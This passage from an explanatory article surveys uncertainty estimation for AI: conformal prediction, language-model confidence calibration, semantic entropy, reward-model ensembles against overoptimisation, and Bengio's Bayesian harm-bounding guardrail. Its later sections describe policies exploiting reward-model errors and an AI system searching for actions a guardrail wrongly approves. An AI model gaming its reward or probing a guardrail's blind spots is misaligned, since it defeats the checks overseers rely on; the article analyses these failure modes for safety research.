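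Hofman and colleagues measured this gap using images that several people had labelled, which let them estimate the true probability of each answer. On microscope images of mouse bone, one conformal method averaged 90.0% coverage, but only 74% of the individual sets held at least 90% of the probability. A method that adapts more to difficult images raised this to 79%, but its sets were larger, averaging 1.82 classes instead of 1.46.

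In the retinal benchmark by Jebeli and colleagues, sets with a 90% target contained the right answer in 86% to 95% of cases. But a set containing both "healthy" and "diseased" is always right and doesn't help a doctor, and the study did not systematically examine set sizes. The counting argument also fails if a new camera makes new cases differ from the calibration cases.

Conformal prediction can use the probabilities from a Bayesian average as its input. Better probabilities make the prediction sets smaller, and the calibration cases provide the coverage. Both conformal prediction and temperature scaling require labelled data from the place of use. A hospital may be able to collect such data, but they may not exist for a rare accident.

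### A language model's own confidence

The probability a language model gives to an answer is one of several estimates of its confidence that don't require a distribution over its weights. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that these probabilities were well calibrated for large models on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Further training can worsen calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after training on human feedback.

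A user can also ask the model to state its confidence. Miao Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated figures mostly lay between 80% and 100% and were too high. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues made the stated confidence part of the training objective. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term in the reward is the Brier score. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of 0.49 if it outputs a confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 if it outputs a confidence of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while training with this reward improved it without reducing accuracy, including on tasks outside the training set.

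Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question repeatedly. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning before computing their entropy. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording. Generating twenty answers takes far longer than generating one, but Hofman and colleagues cut the time from about 66 seconds to 10 on one graphics card by producing them in parallel.

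Their software also implements a way to distinguish ambiguous questions from gaps in the model's knowledge. It rewrites the question in several clearer forms. If the answers differ between forms but agree within each, the question was ambiguous. If the answers vary even within a form, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer.

These measures serve the same purpose as Bayesian adapters and usually need less machinery, but they too can miss falsehoods learned in pretraining.

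### Errors in a learned reward

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer. The reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then learns to produce answers with high scores. A high score can come from a good answer or from an error in the reward model, and the more the policy is optimized for high scores, the more of these errors it exploits.

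Suppose the true quality of answers has a variance of 1, and the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error with the same variance. On average, the best-scoring answer out of 100 scores about 3.5 above the mean, but only half of this gain is true quality and the rest is error. If very large errors are more common than in a Gaussian, the highest scores can come almost entirely from errors, and the true quality of the best-scoring answer falls back towards the average.

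In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one. As a policy optimised a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell, which they called overoptimisation.

Uncertainty could help if the reward models disagree where they are wrong. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When used to choose the best of many sampled answers, this scoring practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved the true score by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimisation, and combining it with a small penalty for moving away from the original model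 prevented overoptimisation.

An example shows both the strength and the limit of this approach. Five reward models each give answer A a score of 2. They give answer B scores of 4, 1, 3, 0.5 and 3.5, which average 2.4. Maximising the average score selects B, while maximising the lowest score selects A. Suppose all five models also give answer C a score of 3 because it is formatted as a list, although people would give it only 1. Both rules then select C, and the models' disagreement about it is zero.

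*Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, reports errors of this kind in ensembles of reward models. The ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. A policy trained to be helpful wrote more of its answers as lists, and one trained to summarise copied more from the source text. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these habits. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, because their errors were more varied. However, most developers can't afford to pretrain a large model several times.

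Adam Yang and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a Laplace approximation in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024). They fitted a Gaussian to the weights of a reward model's adapter and subtracted an uncertainty penalty from each score, which also reduced overoptimisation when choosing among sampled answers. The method needs only one trained reward model, but every draw from the Gaussian shares that model's pretraining, and usually the same comparisons. If people tended to prefer longer answers in those comparisons, more data of the same kind would narrow the posterior around weights that reproduce this bias.

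Coste and colleagues, like Gao, used a reward model's scores as the true scores. This made the true scores easy to measure, but the test misses mistakes that this model shares with the models being tested.

### Bounding the chance of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that checks every action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the chance of harm might be too high. The guardrail uses a posterior over many theories of how the world works. Each theory τ has a posterior probability given the data D and predicts the probability that an action x will cause a specified harm.

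Averaging predictions over theories can understate risk. If a theory with a posterior probability of 1% predicts certain disaster and the others predict none, the average risk is 1%, but disaster is certain if that theory is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore search for plausible theories that predict harm.

Their argument needs a limit on how unlikely the true theory τ* can come to look. Misleading data can lower its posterior, but if τ* is true, the expected value of 1/p(τ* | D) does not increase as data arrive. A standard inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior always stays above a fixed fraction of its prior:

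p(τ* | D) ≥ δ p(τ*)

The posterior of the true theory multiplied by the harm it predicts can't exceed the largest such product among all theories. Dividing by the lower limit on the posterior gives

P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ max_τ [p(τ | D) P(harm | x, τ)] / (δ p(τ*))

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%. Its posterior then stays above 0.0005. If the largest product for some action is 10⁻⁷, the true chance of harm from that action is at most 0.0002. The guardrail can calculate this without knowing which theory is true, but it needs a lower limit for that theory's prior. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the other theories predict different data, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 and the correction almost disappears.

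*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published by Bengio and colleagues in February 2025, proposes a broader design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain observations, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The system would have no goals of its own and, among other uses, could act as a guardrail for systems that do. Bengio founded a nonprofit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

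The bound requires the true theory to be among those considered and to have a reasonable prior. If the prior halves with every bit needed to write a theory down, even a short theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. Unless the data have greatly raised its posterior, a guardrail using the general bound would have to block nearly everything. Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but spreads the prior more thinly and makes the posterior harder to compute.

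The posterior must also be accurate for theories with low posterior probability. In the example, a theory with a posterior of 0.0005 could be the true one. Even if the 720 samples from the 2021 HMC run had been independent, they would have had a 70% chance of missing a theory with that probability. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior and search for alarming theories directly, but the bound doesn't account for that network's errors.

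### Theories outside the model and adversarial inputs

If no theory in the model is true, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, which may concentrate on whichever theory best predicts the observed data. Suppose an action is harmless in every situation seen so far but disastrous in one that has not occurred, and no theory represents the difference. More data then make the guardrail more confident that the action is safe. Near-exact inference did poorly on corrupted images for a related reason, because the prior was implausible for weights that the training data did not constrain.

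Someone also has to specify what counts as harm. A theory can correctly predict what an action will do, but if the specification doesn't count the result as harmful, the calculation will still give a low probability of harm, much as a reward model can give a high score to a wrong answer.

Adversarial inputs are a further problem for approximate posteriors. In a linear classifier, changing each of d inputs by up to ε can move the logit by ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values, weights of average size 0.05 and changes of 3% of the full range, the logit can move by 4.6, enough to reverse a confident prediction. Averaging over a posterior helps only to the extent that the most harmful input changes differ between the sampled networks.

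Ginevra Carbone and colleagues proved in 2020 that the gradients used in adversarial attacks average to zero over the posterior in an idealised limit of very wide networks and unlimited data. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues tested real Bayesian neural networks, including some sampled with HMC, and found them highly vulnerable to fairly simple attacks. The attacks also defeated systems that used Bayesian uncertainty to detect altered inputs. Feng and colleagues attributed earlier reports of robustness partly to experimental errors.

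A guardrail could face the same pressure without a human attacker. An AI system that searches for actions the guardrail will approve may find the guardrail's errors, as a policy finds the errors of a reward model. Bengio's bound covers this case in principle. The limit on the true theory's posterior depends only on the data, so it holds for every action at once, including one chosen to exploit the guardrail. An approximate posterior loses this protection if it leaves out the theory that predicts the harm.
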